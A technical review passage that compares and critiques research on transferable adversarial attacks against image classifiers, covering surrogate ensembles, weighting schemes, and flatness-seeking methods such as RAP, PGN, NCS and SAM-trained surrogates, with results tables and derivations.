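An attacker with only one pretrained network can still produce variants of it. Training ends with a single set of weights, but many other sets would fit the training data about as well. A Bayesian posterior is a probability distribution over possible weights that favours those that fit the data better. MBA (More Bayesian Attack) approximates this distribution with a single run of fine-tuning, samples several models from it and perturbs the input to maximise their average loss. LGV (large geometric vicinity), a simpler related method, continues training with a high learning rate, saves several models along the way and attacks them one after another in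 random order.

A ViT also contains a set of potential classifiers, because its class token exists after every block and not only after the last. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues used this in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*. They pass the class token from block $k$ straight to the final classification head $g$, which gives one classifier per block:

$$F_k(x)=g\big(f_k(\cdots f_1(x))\big),\qquad k=1,\dots,n$$

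Here $f_k$ is the $k$-th block. The attack then maximises the joint loss of all $n$ classifiers, together called a "self-ensemble". For a transformer without a class token, such as Swin, the attack can use the average of the patch tokens instead. The self-ensemble also gives the gradient a short path to the early blocks, much like the virtual connections in VDC.

In the DeiT models that Naseer and colleagues tested, the classifiers at blocks one to six had almost zero accuracy, because the head had been trained only on the last block's token. They therefore added a token refinement module after each block. It arranges the patch tokens in their original grid, runs a small convolutional block over them and averages the result into one vector. It also passes the class token through a linear layer, adds the two vectors and sends the sum to the head. The researchers froze the original weights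 and trained only these modules, for one epoch on ImageNet.

With DeiT-B as the surrogate, MI-FGSM as the base attack and a budget of 16, they report these fooling rates (in %):

| Target | MI-FGSM | Self-ensemble | Self-ensemble with refined tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 44.7 | 54.3 | 70.2 |
| BiT-ResNet-50 | 37.0 | 45.3 | 61.6 |
| ViT-L | 57.5 | 70.4 | 81.3 |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 54.4 | 61.8 | 69.6 |

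The method also made transfer improve with the size of the surrogate. Plain MI-FGSM fooled ResNet-152 about 45% of the time whether the surrogate was DeiT-T, DeiT-S or DeiT-B (5, 22 and 86 million parameters). With refined tokens, the rates were 54.0%, 61.7% and 70.2%. Naseer and colleagues conclude that earlier reports of poor transfer from large ViTs were due to weak attacks rather than weak features.

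Part of the benefit may come from the convolution inside the refinement module, since training it in effect adds a convolutional component to the surrogate. The results with DIM as the base attack suggest this. On DeiT-B, refining the tokens improved the self-ensemble by 5.5 to 7 points on all four convolutional targets, but on four of the five transformer targets the change was about one point or less, and in two cases negative. Similarly, in the benchmark the refined self-ensemble fools the four CNNs 69.2% of the time, about as often as TGR, but fools PiT, Visformer and Swin only 53.1% of the time, compared with 68.5% for TGR. The two attacks use different surrogates in the benchmark, so this comparison is only weak evidence. Repeating the experiments with a refinement module that has no convolution would test the explanation directly.

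### ViT-EnsembleAttack

Cao and colleagues combine real surrogates with random variants of each. They use ViT-B/16, PiT-B, Visformer-S and a distilled version of DeiT-B, and make three variants of every model:

- *Head dropping* switches off each attention head with probability $\tau$, by setting its attention map to zero.
- *Attention scaling* multiplies each entry of the attention map by a random factor between $s-\xi$ and $s+\xi$.
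- *MLP mixing* shuffles the features of the MLP and blends them with the originals, in the proportions $\rho$ and $1-\rho$. With $\rho=0.3$, a feature of 2.0 paired with one of −1.0 becomes 1.1.

Attention scaling resembles the random factors in FPR but is much milder, because its parameters all lie between 0 and 1, which keeps its factors between −1 and 2.

The best amount of randomness depends on the model, so Cao and colleagues search for it with Bayesian optimisation. For each setting of a variant, they craft images on that variant alone with MI-FGSM and count how often these fool the other three surrogates in their original form. They choose the next setting using a statistical model that predicts the success of untried settings from the results so far. They run 50 trials for each of the 12 variants, or 600 in total. The other surrogates stand in for the unknown target, and the trials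 use separate images. This makes the evaluation fairer than tuning on the test models would, although they still seem to have chosen the step size and reweighting settings described below using results on the final targets.

The attack itself runs every variant twice per iteration, for a total of 24 gradients. It also reweights the surrogates. If $L_i$ is the current loss of surrogate $i$ and $L_{\max}$ the largest of these losses, then

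$$w_i=\frac{(L_{\max}/L_i)^b}{\sum_{j}(L_{\max}/L_j)^b},\qquad b=2.$$

Losses of 8, 4, 4 and 2 give weights of 0.04, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.64, so the surrogate that is hardest to fool gets the most weight. This counteracts loss fusion's tendency to keep attacking surrogates it has already fooled. In Cao and colleagues' plain ensemble, for example, the attack had the largest loss on Visformer and nearly always fooled it, but fooled ViT-B/16 and DeiT less than 80% of the time.

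Finally, they triple the step size from 1.6 to 4.8. Ten such steps could change a pixel by 48, so the perturbation must now be projected back onto the budget of 16. The printed algorithm omits this projection, but the code presumably includes it. Larger multiples, such as five or ten, reduced success.

The ablation gives average success rates (in %) over four base attacks and eight targets in each group:

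| Augmentation | Reweighting | Larger steps | ViTs | CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 70.5 | 48.1 |
| no | yes | no | 78.6 | 52.6 |
| no | no | yes | 87.1 | 65.5 |
| no | yes | yes | 89.2 | 66.9 |
| yes | no | no | 93.4 | 78.8 |
| yes | yes | no | 95.7 | 81.0 |
| yes | no | yes | 98.0 | 88.1 |
| yes | yes | yes | 98.4 | 88.3 |

On ViTs, the plain ensemble trails the full attack by 27.9 points, and larger steps alone close 16.6 of them. Larger steps need no extra computation and aren't specific to transformers. The plain ensemble hadn't converged. It failed on a fifth of the images even against its own surrogates, so part of the reported improvement comes from ordinary optimisation. Larger steps may also help by making the noise larger. With steps of 1.6, a pixel reaches the limit only if all ten steps go in the same direction, but with steps of 4.8 it needs only four.

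A fairer test of augmentation is to add it to reweighting and larger steps, where it raises success by 9 points on ViTs and 21 on CNNs. The gain on ViTs can't be much larger because success there is already close to 100%, but the gain on CNNs is substantial and is the best evidence that the random variants improve transfer. Dropping MLP mixing lowered success more than dropping either of the other two augmentations. Cao and colleagues suggest that this is because the other two both act on attention, so the variants are less diverse without MLP mixing.

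The same issue affects the comparison with earlier attacks. Cao and colleagues report a lead of 15.3 points over SMER on CNNs, but SMER used the standard step. With the standard step, their attack averages 81.0%, and the lead falls to about eight points.

One of the eight ViT targets is adversarially trained, yet every method, even the weakest, fools it 97% to 98% of the time, so it is no use for comparing them. Without that target, the plain ensemble's average success rate is 66.6%. In the table of CNN results, the figures for the eighth target, a convolution-attention hybrid called MobileViTv2, equal the average of the other seven in all 20 rows. The column is evidently mislabelled, and the real results for that model are missing.

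### When better weighting helps

Cao and colleagues ran SVRE, AdaEA and SMER on their four transformer surrogates, while the benchmark of Wang and colleagues ran them on four CNNs. These are the average success rates (in %) with MI-FGSM as the base:

| Attack | Cao and colleagues: eight ViTs | Cao and colleagues: seven CNNs | Benchmark: four transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 75.5 | 57.9 | 54.4 |
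| SVRE | 97.4 | 80.9 | 54.2 |
| AdaEA | 92.9 | 69.8 | 54.1 |
| SMER | 97.4 | 81.0 | 55.3 |
| MBA | – | – | 71.0 |

SVRE beats the plain ensemble by more than 20 points in two columns but shows no gain in the third. Much of this difference probably depends on whether the plain ensemble has converged. In the benchmark, it fools each of its surrogates at least 99.4% of the time, so there is little left to optimise. Where the plain ensemble stops before converging, SVRE's inner steps give it many more chances to improve the image, even if its correction for variance across models has no effect.

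A third experiment fits this explanation. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, attacked VGG-16, Inception-v3 and Visformer together. The plain ensemble fooled these surrogates 99.9%, 97.5% and 88.9% of the time, which is close to convergence. SVRE did worse than the plain ensemble on transformers, fooling ViT-B/16 32.4% of the time compared with 37.3%, and PiT 49.2% compared with 53.8%. An easy direct test of the explanation would be to give the plain ensemble larger steps or more iterations until it fools all its surrogates, and only then compare it with SVRE.

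Wang and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that equal weights are suboptimal and that methods which adapt the weights or regularise the gradients outperform plain ensembles. On the transformer targets, SMER leads the plain ensemble by less than a point, SVRE and AdaEA are slightly behind it, and the Common Weakness Attack (CWA), which the next section covers, is almost 15 points behind. On the five defences, AdaEA is one point ahead of the plain ensemble, while SVRE and SMER are one or two points behind.

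MBA is the clear exception, but it's hard to tell which surrogates each attack used. The benchmark lists the same four for every attack, yet the Ghost method, which attacks randomly altered copies of a network, fools ResNet-50 99.3% of the time and Inception-v3 only 51.6%, so it must have used ResNet-50 alone. MBA also starts from a single network by design, and may have done so here. If it did, its 17-point lead over attacking four separately trained CNNs is remarkable, but it would be unclear whether the benefit comes from sampling several models or from the fine-tuning, which changes the surrogate itself.

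Using more surrogates doesn't replace the methods of the previous section. In the benchmark, BSR on ResNet-50 alone reaches 77% success on the four transformer targets, well above the plain ensemble of four, though each iteration takes five times as much computation. The two approaches combine well. When Yao and colleagues added SIA, another image-transformation attack, to their ensemble of three, success on ViT-B/16 rose from 37.3% to 75.9%.

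### Vulnerability and diversity

Researchers disagree about whether surrogates should be diverse. MBA and SMER try to increase diversity, while SVRE and AdaEA reduce the differences between gradients. Yao and colleagues offer a theory that should cover both approaches.

They treat a trained model as a random draw from a population of possible models. For a perturbed image $x$, let $L_P(x)$ be the average loss over the whole population and $L_E(x)$ the average over the attacker's $N$ surrogates. The attacker can only maximise $L_E$. If $x^*$ is the image within the budget with the highest $L_P$, the transferability error of $x$ is

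$$TE(x)=L_P(x^*)-L_P(x).$$

The error is zero for the most transferable image possible, $x^*$. The attacker's image has at least as high an $L_E$ as $x^*$, so its error is at most twice the largest gap between $L_P$ and $L_E$ over all images. The attack therefore transfers well if the surrogates represent the population well.

Now take a model that outputs a single number $f$ for a label $y$ of 1 or −1, with squared loss. Write $\bar f$ for the average output over the population. Then

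$$\mathbb{E}(f-y)^2=\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\bar f)+(\bar f-y)\big]^2=\mathbb{E}(f-\bar f)^2+(\bar f-y)^2,$$

because the cross term $2(\bar f-y)\,\mathbb{E}(f-\bar f)$ is zero. Substituting this for $L_P(x)$ gives the vulnerability-diversity decomposition:

$$TE(x)=L_P(x^*)-\underbrace{(\bar f-y)^2}_{\text{vulnerability}}-\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(f)}_{\text{diversity}}$$

The same algebra works for a finite set of models. If the label is 1 and two models output −0.8 and 0.2, their losses are 3.24 and 0.64, with a mean of 1.94. The average output is −0.3, so the vulnerability is $1.3^2=1.69$. Each output is 0.5 from the average, so the diversity is $0.5^2=0.25$. Vulnerability and diversity add up to the mean loss of 1.94.

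Both terms reduce the error, and Yao and colleagues infer that an attacker should choose strong and diverse surrogates, but the decomposition doesn't support the advice about diversity. The variance in the theorem is over the whole population of models, from which the target is also assumed to come. Swapping one surrogate for another doesn't change that population. It affects the error only through the image it produces, and the theorem doesn't show that diverse surrogates produce an image on which the population disagrees.

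It isn't even clear that disagreement is desirable. If both models in the example had output −0.39, their mean loss would again be about 1.94, but with no diversity. If the sign of the output decides the label, the image would then fool both models, whereas with outputs of −0.8 and 0.2 it fools only one. So at equal loss, an attacker who cares about the success rate should prefer agreement.

A second theorem has more to do with the choice of surrogates. It bounds the transferability error by a sum of two terms. One is $4\mathcal{R}_N$, where $\mathcal{R}_N$ measures how easily images could match an arbitrary pattern of high and low losses across the surrogates. The other shrinks as the number of surrogates grows, and grows with the statistical dependence between them. This does favour surrogates that are unlike each other. However, the bound is very loose. For fully independent surrogates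 and a loss between 0 and 1, it is, with 95% confidence,

$$TE\le 4\mathcal{R}_N+\sqrt{170/N}.$$

The error can't exceed 1 in this case, so the bound is uninformative for fewer than about 170 surrogates.

Both theorems also rest on the assumption that surrogates and target share a population. Yao and colleagues suggest that it could be the population of all accurate classifiers. That would include both CNNs and ViTs, but four CNNs are hardly a representative sample of it. The plain ensemble in the benchmark fools its surrogates almost every time and ViT only 32.2% of the time. (The next section includes a bound that allows surrogate and target to differ.)

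The dispute about diversity is partly about wording, because an attacker can choose very different surrogates and then look for a direction that increases all their losses. SVRE and AdaEA address only the search for that direction, so their use of gradient agreement is compatible with a diverse ensemble.

### What the 54-model experiments show

To test their theory, Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks on each of three datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They used six architectures, MLPs with one to three hidden layers and CNNs with one to three convolutional layers. They trained each architecture with every combination of three kinds of data transformation and three strengths of weight decay, which keeps weights small. The target was a ResNet-18.

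Over 20 attack steps, attack success and loss rose steadily, but the variance of the predictions, the measure of diversity here, did not always. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it rose and then fell. On CIFAR-10, it kept rising for MLPs, but for CNNs it fell under weak weight decay and rose under strong weight decay. The variance was also about ten times smaller than the loss, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that vulnerability outweighs diversity. Transfer improved even where diversity was falling, which is more evidence against using diversity to guide attacks.

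They then increased the number of surrogates to as many as 18, and the attack succeeded more often on all three datasets. But they added the MLPs first and the CNNs afterwards. Since the target is also a CNN, the later surrogates resemble it more, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more surrogates from the benefit of more similar ones.

Their third recommendation is to use simpler surrogates if the attack overfits. On ImageNet they fine-tuned the three surrogates with a loss that encourages sparse outputs and slightly reduces the size of the weights. This raised the plain ensemble's success rate from 37.3% to 39.0% on ViT-B/16 and from 66.7% to 68.1% on Swin. The gains are consistent but small, and they could come from the extra training, since there was no control fine-tuned with the ordinary loss.

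### How success grows with the number of surrogates

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, went up to 64 surrogates, a mixture of convolutional networks and transformers. They ran targeted attacks on 100 images with a perturbation budget of 8, and tested seven other models, including Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt. With $T$ surrogates, the success rate followed

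$$\mathrm{ASR}=\alpha\log T+C.$$

Every doubling of the ensemble therefore adds the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If one surrogate gave 20% and two gave 30%, eight would give 50% and 64 would give 80%. This law must eventually fail, because success can't exceed 100%. Untargeted attacks reach that limit so quickly that Liu and colleagues had to lower the perturbation budget to 2 to see the trend. At the usual budget of 16, a large ensemble would probably succeed so often that better weighting schemes could show little improvement.

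The formula describes Liu and colleagues' main attack, which combines the frequency changes of SSM with CWA. With plain MI-FGSM, success also rose with the number of surrogates, but more slowly. They attribute this to conflicting gradients: as the ensemble grows, the gradients of different models cancel until the average is close to zero and the optimisation stalls. MI-FGSM normalises each gradient, so a small average can't be the problem by itself. The remaining gradient must also fail to point in a useful direction. They found that CWA and SVRE avoid the problem, so SVRE may be worth the extra computation with dozens of surrogates, even though it adds nothing to a converged ensemble of four.

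*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) also reports higher success with 10 surrogates than with four, and higher still with 20. That attack queries the target as well, so its results don't measure transfer alone.

Liu and colleagues also derive convergence rates for surrogates drawn independently from one distribution, but they note that their real models don't strictly meet this condition and that the theorems don't directly explain the measured curve. A simpler explanation is that a larger random selection is more likely to include a model similar to the target. This fits their observation that results for small ensembles varied a lot depending on which models were included. To separate the effect of number from that of similarity, one could grow two ensembles side by side against the same ViT target, one with only CNNs and one that also includes transformers. If the CNN-only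 ensemble levelled off while the mixed one kept improving, the kind of surrogate would matter more than the number.

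## Seeking flat regions of the loss

A larger ensemble is more likely to contain a model that resembles the target. The attacks in this section are designed for a target that differs from the surrogate. They search for an image whose loss stays high even if the target's loss surface is shifted slightly from the surrogate's.

Suppose the surrogate's loss has two peaks, and $x$ is the position along a line through each of them. Near the top, one peak follows $10-100(x-1)^2$ and the other $8-5(x-1)^2$. An ordinary attack maximises the surrogate's loss, so it favours the sharp peak, where the loss reaches 10 rather than 8. Suppose also that the target's loss has the same shape but is shifted by 0.3 in the positive $x$ direction. At $x=1$, the target's loss is then $10-100\times0.09=1$ on the sharp peak and $8-5\times0.09=7.55$ on the flat one.

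The flat peak gives the higher loss whenever the shift is larger than about 0.145. At a shift of 0.1, the sharp peak still gives the higher loss, 9.0 compared with 7.95. If the target has no peak there, flatness on the surrogate doesn't help. The argument therefore holds only if the two surfaces have roughly the same shape and the shift between them is moderate.

### Flat for the image or flat for the weights

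Input-space flatness means that the loss stays high when the perturbed image moves slightly. For a perturbed image $x'$ and a surrogate with weights $w$, one measure of its absence is the worst drop in the loss within a radius $\rho$:

$$\mathcal{L}(f_w(x'),y)-\min_{\|n\|\le\rho}\mathcal{L}(f_w(x'+n),y)$$

Weight-space flatness means that the surrogate's average loss over the training images, $L(w)$, changes little when its weights $w$ move slightly. It is measured by the largest increase in loss when the weights move by at most $\rho$, $\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}L(w+v)-L(w)$. An attacker gets weight-space flatness by changing how they train the surrogate, whereas input-space flatness comes from changing the attack.

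Flatness in the weights and flatness in the input partly overlap. If the network's first layer multiplies the whole image $x$ by a matrix $W$, moving the image by $n$ has the same effect on the output as adding $Wn\,x^\top/\|x\|^2$ to $W$. A surrogate that is robust to changes in its first layer is therefore also robust to some changes in its input. But training only makes the surrogate flat around clean images with a low loss, while the attacker wants flatness around a perturbed image with a high loss.

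Both approaches borrow from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method based on the observation that networks in flat minima often generalise better. SAM first moves the weights a distance $\rho$ uphill, by $v=\rho\,\nabla L(w)/\|\nabla L(w)\|$. It then computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights:

$$w\leftarrow w-\alpha\,\nabla L(w+v)$$

At the bottom of a narrow valley in the loss, the ordinary gradient is almost zero, so training settles there. SAM instead uses the gradient a little way up the wall, which is still large, so the weights keep moving until they reach a wider valley. This requires computing two gradients per step.

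### Attacks on the worst neighbour

Reverse Adversarial Perturbation (RAP, 2022) is close to SAM turned upside down. It maximises the lowest loss in the neighbourhood of the image:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\min_{\|n\|_\infty\le\rho}\;\mathcal{L}(f(x'+n),y)$$

At each iteration, RAP's inner loop takes about ten gradient-sign steps that lower the loss, to find the harmful shift $n$. The attack then updates $x'$ using the gradient at $x'+n$. RAP usually runs for 400 iterations and skips the inner loop for the first 100, because the image otherwise takes too long to reach a region of high loss. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling* (Qiu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) puts the original RAP at 2,500 gradient computations per image, compared with ten for MI-FGSM.

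A cheaper approach is to penalise the size of the gradient, since the loss can't change quickly where its gradient is small. GNP (Gradient Norm Penalty) and PGN (Penalizing Gradient Norm) both do this, and maximise

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x'),y)-\lambda\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(f(x'),y)\|_2 .$$

The gradient of the penalty is $Hu$, where $H$ is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) and $u$ the unit vector along the gradient. A finite difference avoids computing $H$. With a small step $h$, the product $Hu$ is approximately the gradient at $x'$ minus the gradient at $x'-hu$, divided by $h$. Substituting this gives

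$$(1-\delta)\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(x')+\delta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(x'-hu),\qquad\delta=\lambda/h .$$

The attack thus mixes the gradient at the image with the gradient at a point slightly downhill. With $\delta=1$, it uses only the downhill gradient, which makes it SAM's update applied to the image.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (Ge, Liu et al., 2023) introduced PGN and got the best transfer with $\delta=0.5$. In its tests, I-FGSM took 52 seconds for 1,000 images, compared with 470 seconds when the exact Hessian term was added and 96 when a finite difference approximated it. The approximation lowered the success rate by only about one percentage point. The printed algorithm mistakenly divides the gradient by the sum of its absolute values, which would move each pixel value by an average of about 0.000006 on the 255 scale and make the two gradients in the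 finite difference practically identical. The code presumably takes a larger step.

The other difference between PGN and GNP is that, at each iteration, PGN draws 20 random points around the image, up to 48 away in every pixel value, and averages the mixed gradient over them. It therefore computes 40 gradients per iteration.

Qiu and colleagues also draw 20 random points, but then push each one towards lower loss before computing its gradient. Their method, neighbourhood conditional sampling (NCS), aims for a high average loss and a small standard deviation:

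$$\max_{x'}\;\min_{x_i'}\;\big[\mathrm{mean}(\mathcal{L})-\lambda\,\mathrm{sd}(\mathcal{L})\big],$$

where each $x_i'$ lies within a small radius of random point $x_i$. The random points can differ from the image by up to 32, and the push is at most 2.4. To avoid an inner loop, NCS takes the direction of the push from gradients it has already computed in the two previous iterations. It therefore needs only 20 gradients per iteration, half as many as PGN.

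Qiu and colleagues show that RAP and PGN are special cases of their formula. With a single sample, the standard deviation is zero and the formula reduces to RAP's. In a small neighbourhood without the push, the standard deviation is proportional to the size of the gradient, which gives PGN's penalty. However, the printed value of $\lambda$, the weight on the standard deviation, is the step size divided by the number of iterations, or about 0.0006 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The standard deviation can hardly affect the update at that weight, so in practice neighbourhood conditional sampling (NCS) averages gradients at slightly displaced points. Maximin Expected Flatness (MEF), the strongest gradient-based attack in the 2026 benchmark, uses NCS and also reuses earlier gradients.

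The Common Weakness Attack (CWA) extends the idea to several surrogates. Near a peak $p_i$ of surrogate $i$, the loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_i(x')\approx\mathcal{L}_i(p_i)+\tfrac12(x'-p_i)^\top H_i(x'-p_i).$$

One image usually can't maximise every surrogate's loss at once, but its loss on each stays near the maximum if the peaks are flat and close together. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) summarises CWA's objective as the average loss with a penalty on the size of the Hessians, which CWA reduces with a step like SAM's.

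### Flatness or averaging

The success rates (in %) below come from the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The benchmark includes two attacks that average nearby gradients but have no flatness term, variance tuning (VMI-FGSM) and Gradient Relevance Attack (GRA). GRA also makes smaller updates to pixels whose gradient keeps changing sign.

| Attack | Flatness term | Averages many nearby gradients | ViT | Swin |
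|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | no | no | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| GNP | yes | no | 16.9 | 36.4 |
| RAP | yes | no | 23.8 | 53.7 |
| VMI-FGSM | no | yes | 31.9 | 53.5 |
| GRA | no | yes | 46.3 | 70.9 |
| PGN | yes | yes | 50.1 | 73.6 |
| MEF | yes | yes | 68.4 | 88.3 |

GNP and PGN penalise the same quantity, but PGN's success rate against ViT is 33 percentage points higher. GRA, which has no penalty, comes within four points of PGN. On these figures, PGN's success comes mostly from averaging rather than from the gradient penalty.

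The ablations by Ge and colleagues fit this reading. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, adding the penalty at a single random neighbour raised average success by 5.3 points for I-FGSM and 7.2 for MI-FGSM, whereas the full PGN attack beats MI-FGSM by about 39 points on average over six black-box models. The penalty may work better when averaged over many points, so the cleanest comparison is PGN with $\delta=0$, which keeps the 20 samples and drops the penalty. Transfer improved as Ge and colleagues raised $\delta$ to 0.5, so the penalty contributes something.

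But averaging gradients is itself a way to look for flat regions. If every pixel value gets independent random noise between $-b$ and $b$, the average loss for small $b$ is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(x')+\frac{b^2}{6}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H .$$

The trace of the Hessian, $\mathrm{tr}\,H$, adds up the curvature in all directions and is negative at a peak, so averaging lowers sharp peaks more than flat ones. In the opening example with $b=0.3$, the sharp peak averages 7.0 and the flat one 7.85, so the flat peak is higher after averaging, without any explicit penalty. The table therefore can't rule out flatness as the explanation, but it does suggest that the useful kind is average rather than worst-case flatness.

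The loss around an image can easily be flat under random noise but sharp under the worst-case shifts that RAP looks for. An image of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours has 268,203 values. Along a direction that spreads evenly over all of them, random noise of up to 48 per value typically moves the image about 28 units, while a worst-case shift of only 16 per value moves it almost 8,300.

If worst-case flatness were what mattered most, RAP should do very well, since it optimises that directly. Qiu and colleagues measured flatness for nine attacks, using the loss at 100 random points around each perturbed image. Their "loss slope" is the average change in the loss divided by the distance, so a lower value means a flatter region. These are four of the attacks, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and convolutional networks as targets:

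| Attack | Loss slope | Standard deviation of the loss | Transfer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMI-FGSM | 0.369 | 0.3946 | 79.1 |
| RAP | 0.065 | 0.3939 | 79.6 |
| PGN | 0.100 | 0.3940 | 89.4 |
| NCS | 0.063 | 0.3937 | 94.0 |

The loss around RAP's adversarial images is almost six times as flat as around those of EMI-FGSM, which averages gradients along the previous update direction, but the two sets of images transfer equally well. The loss is also flatter around RAP's images than around PGN's, yet RAP's transfer ten points worse. The pattern is the same on Inception-v3.

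Flatness correlates with transfer across all nine attacks. Qiu and colleagues report rank correlations with transfer of −0.92 and −1 for the standard deviation, and −0.90 and −0.87 for the loss slope, on ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 respectively. The values in their table give −0.88 and −0.95 for the standard deviation, so their conclusion that it is the better predictor isn't clearly supported. More importantly, comparing nine attacks that differ in many ways can't establish that flatness causes transfer. Newer attacks also average more gradients, which alone could produce both the flatness and the transfer.

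MEF's lead is harder to explain by the number of samples. It beats PGN by 18 points on ViT, and if it uses as many gradients as NCS, it does so with half as many as PGN. The location of the samples must therefore matter as well as their number. Pushing each sample towards lower loss before using it may well be a better way to find flat regions. Against defences, the results are mixed. MEF is more than 11 points ahead of PGN on HGD, but it reaches 47.6% on the adversarially trained model, slightly less than PGN and GRA.

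RAP's results also vary widely between papers. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Ge and colleagues report that it fools one adversarially trained version of that network 56.9% of the time, while Qiu and colleagues report 16.3%. Both groups used 400 iterations, ten inner steps and a late start at iteration 100. This 40-point gap for nominally the same attack is larger than most of the differences that either group wants to explain.

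### Early stopping and flat surrogates

Perturbations often transfer better from a surrogate whose training was stopped early. One popular explanation is that a network first learns robust features, which are patterns that help classification and survive small perturbations, and later learns brittle ones that make it a worse surrogate.

Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, tested this explanation with altered versions of CIFAR-10 that contain mostly robust or mostly non-robust features. If it were right, transfer from a surrogate trained on the robust version should fall during training, and transfer from one trained on the non-robust version should rise. Instead, both peaked between epochs 50 and 100 and then declined. When they trained a surrogate on the ordinary data and attacked targets trained on the altered versions, the same surrogate epoch gave the best transfer to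 every target.

Their own explanation starts with the learning rate. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 50 and 100. For each of ten targets, the best surrogate came from epochs 51 to 55, just after the first cut. They then trained with a single cut at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125, and the peak in transfer moved with it. With a constant learning rate, transfer levelled off without peaking. The sharpness of the loss in weight space dropped abruptly at each cut, then slowly rose again as training continued and transfer declined.

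This shows convincingly that the peak depends on the learning rate, but less convincingly that it depends on sharpness, since a cut in the learning rate changes many things at once. Training for flatness directly is a better test. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 surrogate and a perturbation budget of 4, Gubri and colleagues report these averages over ten targets:

| Surrogate training | Success (%) | Training cost |
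|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full length | 17.8 | 1 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 20.0 | 0.77 |
| Average of late weights (SWA) | 20.8 | 1 |
| SAM with a large radius | 48.8 | 2 |
| Adaptive SAM variant with a large radius | 53.1 | 2 |
| Slight adversarial training | 49.7 | 4 |

SAM normally uses a radius of $\rho=0.05$ to improve accuracy, but a larger radius of $\rho=0.3$ was best for transfer. On the smaller ResNet-18, $\rho=0.3$ lowered clean ImageNet accuracy from 69.8% with ordinary training to 67.9%, so the surrogate gives better transfer without being a better classifier. Strong regularisation in general doesn't explain the better transfer either, because more weight decay made transfer worse.

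SAM's benefits could still come from something other than flatness. Gubri and colleagues cite research suggesting that sharpness-minimising methods also have other effects. Slight adversarial training, covered in the next section, is about as successful but works differently.

Early stopping also seems to do little against transformers. For the two Vision Transformers among the ten ImageNet targets, transfer levelled off at a low rate after the second cut in the learning rate and didn't decline late in training. Stopping earlier wouldn't have improved transfer to these models, so late overfitting can't be the main reason that noise from an ordinary ResNet-50 fails on a ViT.

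Gubri and colleagues combined their flat surrogate with other attacks, again with a budget of 4:

| Attack | Ordinary surrogate | Flat surrogate (SAM, large radius) |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 17.8 | 48.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 26.8 | 59.6 |
| RAP | 26.2 | 56.2 |
| DIM | 47.0 | 72.5 |
| LGV | 53.5 | 54.7 |

RAP adds about eight points to I-FGSM on either surrogate. The paper's conclusion that input-space and weight-space flatness help in separate ways seems right but incomplete. Momentum adds slightly more than RAP on both surrogates, with a tiny fraction of the computation.

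LGV, which saves several models while it continues training at a high learning rate, gains only 1.2 points from the flat surrogate. Gubri and colleagues describe the two as complementary, but such a small gain suggests that LGV already provides most of what SAM does. This would make sense, since the LGV paper explains the method's success in terms of a misalignment between surrogate and target in weight space, much like the shifted peaks above.

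*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) pursues both kinds of flatness, a smoother model and a flatter peak, in one attack. The method adjusts the surrogate's weights using the perturbed images that the attack generates, so the tuning needs no extra data. Pursuing both at once may be good for an attacker, but it makes it hard to tell which of the two helps.

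### What the transferability bound covers

Zheng and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to seek flat regions. They use a loss that is high when the attack fails, and call its average over a population of models the risk. Let $P_S$ be the population from which the surrogates come and $P_T$ the one from which the target comes. With $\hat R_S$ for the average over the attacker's $K$ surrogates, they prove that with high probability

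$$R_T(x')\le\hat R_S(x')+\underbrace{\max_{\|n\|_2\le\rho}\hat R_S(x'+n)-\hat R_S(x')}_{\text{sharpness}}+\frac{1}{c_1}D(P_T\|P_S)+c_2r+e_K .$$

Here $D$ is the discrepancy between the two populations, $e_K$ is an error term that shrinks as $K$ grows, and $r$ is an upper bound on the image's risk over the surrogate population. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ must satisfy a condition that depends on how $D$ measures the discrepancy.

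The proof splits the risk on the target population into the risk on the surrogate population and the gap between the two risks. Zheng and colleagues bound the surrogate risk with a PAC-Bayes theorem, a standard tool for estimating performance on new cases from a finite sample. This step introduces the sharpness and $e_K$ terms. The discrepancy term bounds the gap.

A PAC-Bayes theorem assumes that the test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. In a transfer attack, the cases are models. Even if a ResNet-50 and a ViT learned from the same photographs, they differ in architecture and in how they were trained, so the ViT doesn't come from the distribution that produced the ResNet. Zheng and colleagues use this pair to explain why earlier arguments for flatness, which ignored the difference between distributions, don't hold.

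Their bound fixes the argument but gives flatness a smaller role than one might expect. The sharpness term only helps an image that fools the attacker's ResNets to fool other ResNets from the same population. The difference between ResNets and ViTs is entirely in $D$, and moving the image to a flatter region of the loss does not reduce $D$.

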